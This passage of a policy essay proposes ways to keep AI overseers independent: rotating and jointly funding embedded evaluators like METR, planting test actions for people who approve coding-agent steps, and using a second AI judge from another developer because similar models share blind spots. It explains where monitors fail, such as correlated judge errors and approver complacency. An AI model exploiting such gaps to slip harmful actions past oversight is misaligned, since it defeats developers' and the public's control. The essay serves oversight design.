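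METR's published work gives some evidence against the harshest view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator anxious to please could easily have left that out. A single disagreement can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened to stop a release, but a critic or a successor could track such disagreements over several years.

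### Who can check the evaluator

METR's main assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it can be for outsiders to review an embedded evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration.

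Under the terms of that assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR says at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This right to remove information was much wider than the categories Anthropic had announced in October, though the work had begun two months earlier.

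A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing details could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The redactions may be justified, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger that METR was there to assess. But they make METR like an auditor whose files nobody else can inspect. If METR became more lenient towards Anthropic, readers of its public reports probably couldn't tell. A second organisation with the same access could redo part of the work without anything becoming public. Having several evaluators at each company, as the Forum calls for, would make this possible, but only if their work overlaps.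 The four organisations at OpenAI each cover a different subject, so none checks another's conclusions.

### What rotation would cost

METR's time as an outside assessor may be better measured in assessments than in years. It assessed early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, which is recent compared with the ten years a European audit firm could stay. But METR lists nine assessments of OpenAI's models, made with the company's cooperation, between March 2023 and June 2026, as many rounds as an Italian audit firm completes in its nine-year term.

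When an evaluator judges each model against the one before, every release is another chance to accept a small step, so the risk of drift grows with the number of releases. Friendship and trust between evaluators and developers probably depend more on how much time has passed and how many hours they spend in the same office. A developer that releases a model every few months could therefore face drift from these comparisons long before its evaluators grow too close to its staff. Judging every model against a fixed baseline would address that drift without replacing any evaluators.

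METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests one way to tie evaluations less closely to model releases. It covers whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals. Without a release to clear, evaluators have more time to look back at the first model they reviewed.

How much is lost when an experienced evaluator leaves depends on what they know. Knowledge of a particular model goes out of date within months, so a newcomer soon knows almost as much about the current model as anyone else. Handovers should concentrate on knowledge of the company, which lasts longer. This includes which team's figures need checking, which monitoring gaps have been reported as nearly fixed for a year, and who can actually stop a training run.

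Rotation might take up a lot of time because new evaluators have to learn how the company works. The METR team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, so an evaluator who needed three months to learn would still be learning when such an assessment ended. If a permanent team of six replaced two people each year, and each replacement spent three months learning, it would lose six of its 72 person-months, or about 8% of its time. The three months is a guess. Nuclear inspectors took one to two years to get to know a plant, and at that rate the permanent team would always be short of people who knew the company.

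The shortage of replacements is a harder limit. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies couldn't get fresh eyes by swapping evaluators. Until more organisations can do the work, a rotation rule might just replace an evaluator with a firm that has closer commercial ties. Individuals are easier to move, because an evaluator who has spent three years at one developer could go to another and keep most of their technical skill, as the experienced factory auditors could when they moved between sites.

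For now, short contracts may threaten independence more than long tenure does. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI and intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, on terms the two have not settled. Apollo has four months. Both have a reason to avoid a quarrel before the next agreement, as Italian audit firms did when they had three-year appointments. Italy switched to a single long appointment, and an AI company could do the same by agreeing to a fixed term that it can't cut short or renew. Evaluators would then have time to learn how the company works and would not have to worry about renewal.

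### People who approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many coding agents ask a person to approve each step that could do damage. Users can instead turn on automatic approval and interrupt when they see something wrong.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

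Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and good managers supervise capable colleagues in a similar way.

The figures are also compatible with complacency. A user can interrupt more often because the agent has misunderstood the task, without ever checking whether it is deleting the wrong files. Users also need to interrupt more when nobody refuses actions beforehand, so they could be stopping fewer bad actions in total even though interruptions rose from 5% to 9%. People who had bad experiences may also have quit long before their 750th session, which could leave the more trusting users, just as the auditors who stay longest with a client may be those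 who never challenge it.

Approval rates don't show whether overseers are careful, either. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission requests. If nearly all the requests are harmless, a careful person and a careless one will both approve nearly all of them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time, and may work for months before anything happens to correct the habit.

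Research on automation gives some reason to worry. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people work in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The participants had done the task for hours, not years. They also had other tasks to do at the same time, but the same is true of a programmer who answers email while supervising an agent.

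A company can find out whether its staff have become skilled or complacent by planting test actions, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. The company would occasionally have the agent request something it plainly shouldn't do, and block the action even if the supervisor approved it. After 20 such requests, a supervisor who catches 90% should have stopped about 18, and one who catches 60% about 12. Comparing new and experienced users would show whether familiarity makes people better or worse at catching bad requests, and comparing automatic with step-by-step approval would show how much detection is lost by changing the method.

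A supervisor who knows the project can catch mistakes that a stranger would miss, such as a seemingly ordinary clean-up command that will erase the only copy of a file. Replacing the main supervisor every few weeks would lose that knowledge. A less disruptive option is to keep the supervisor and have a colleague from another project review a random sample of the actions the supervisor allowed. The colleague should see the agent's requests but not the supervisor's decisions, as in a blind forensic check.

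### AI models that judge other models

Companies increasingly have one AI model check another's work, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents produce. The checking model may grade answers in a test, or read an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones.

A model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its responses, stay the same until the developer changes them, so the model doesn't grow fond of the systems it judges. If each check starts in a new conversation, the thousandth agent gets the same treatment as the first. Starting a new copy does give a fresh look in one respect. When a judge has followed a long task and approved forty small steps, it has those approvals in front of it as it assesses the next step, whereas a new copy would assess that step without them.

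Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a new copy tends to make the same mistakes as the old one. If the model has learned that a certain kind of shortcut is acceptable, a new copy will accept it too. Asking again may give a different answer when the model was close to undecided, so repetition catches some slips, but it works less well against mistakes the model makes consistently.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures how far two models' mistakes overlap. Simply counting how often they agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Suppose each answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their results were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and would happen to choose the same wrong option on a third of those.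 They would therefore agree on about 65.3% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 83%, the score is:

(83 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.51

A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The research mostly used exam-style questions with known answers, so it doesn't directly show how often a judge would miss a dangerous action by a similar model. But the likely cause is a blind spot that both models share, which would apply to dangerous actions too.

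Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design shared more errors. But large, accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when their designs and developers differed. They may have learned from much of the same text, or from each other's answers.

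The overlap can matter more than the second judge's accuracy. Suppose the first judge misses 10% of harmful actions:

| Second judge | Share of the first judge's misses that it also misses | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model | 90% | 9% |
| A newer model from the same developer | 70% | 7% |
| A model from another developer | 40% | 4% |
| A judge whose errors are unrelated | 10% | 1% |

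The numbers are invented, except that the last column is calculated from the others. A developer can get real numbers by testing both judges on cases that people have checked carefully. The best choice is the judge that catches most of what the first judge missed, even if its overall score is lower, as long as its false alarms don't overwhelm the people who have to read them.

Replacing the judge with a newer version is a poor substitute for rotation, partly because the developer may have trained the new judge and the new model it will check on similar data, so both may have the same new fault. A competitor's model may not share that fault, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to send private records to another company. The developer could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, accepting a somewhat weaker judge to get one that makes different mistakes.

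### An illustrative schedule

This schedule is for a hypothetical AI developer with a team of six embedded evaluators, a few hundred staff who supervise agents, and an AI judge that screens the agents' actions. The lengths and percentages are illustrative.

| Overseer | Arrangement | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation organisation | One five-year appointment that the company can't end early or renew. Several developers pay into a fund, which chooses and pays the evaluators. | Evidence from Gujarat's pollution auditors for central choice and payment. The five years is an analogy with company audits. |
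| Individual evaluators | Three-year terms, with two of the six people replaced each year. | Analogy with inspectors and audit partners |
| Moves between jobs | No evaluator joins the company within a year of leaving the team, and no former employee evaluates it within four years. | Analogy with bank examiners and with *PNAS*'s rule for authors |
| Outside review | Twice a year, a second organisation with equal access answers three questions from the original records before it sees the team's answers. | Evidence from forensic laboratories that knowing the first answer discourages disagreement |
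| People who approve actions | Each gets 20 planted requests every six months, and a colleague from another project reads a sample of what they approved. | Analogy with airport screening |
| AI judge | A model from another developer rereads what the first judge cleared. | Direct evidence that similar models make similar mistakes, mostly from exam questions |
| Fixed baseline | Every January, the team compares the latest models and safety rules with those of the first year. | Arithmetic |

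The fund would stagger the evaluators' terms by appointing two of the first six for one year, two for two years and two for three. After the first year, four of the six would always have at least a year's experience of the company. Each pair of newcomers would write down their own concerns before the handover briefing.

The second AI judge should read everything if the company can afford it. Suppose the first judge clears 10,000 actions a week, of which 20 are harmful, and the second judge would catch 60% of those. Rereading all 10,000 would catch about 12 harmful actions a week. A random 5% sample would contain one harmful action a week on average, and the second judge would catch one roughly every twelve days. Over several months, the sample would be enough to estimate how much the first judge misses, but it would stop little harm.

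A company that can't do all of this should start with the baseline, the second judge and the blind review, which have the best evidence behind them and don't move anyone off work they know. There is also good evidence for changing who chooses and pays the evaluators, but several companies or a government would have to agree to it. The three-year limit on individuals has the weakest evidence and uses up the people in shortest supply, so it can wait until there are enough of them.

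The blind reviews would also help the company judge whether three years is the right length for a rotation, by showing whether evaluators miss more in their first year or their third. With only six evaluators and two reviews a year, the company would need to pool its results with other developers' before it could conclude much from them.
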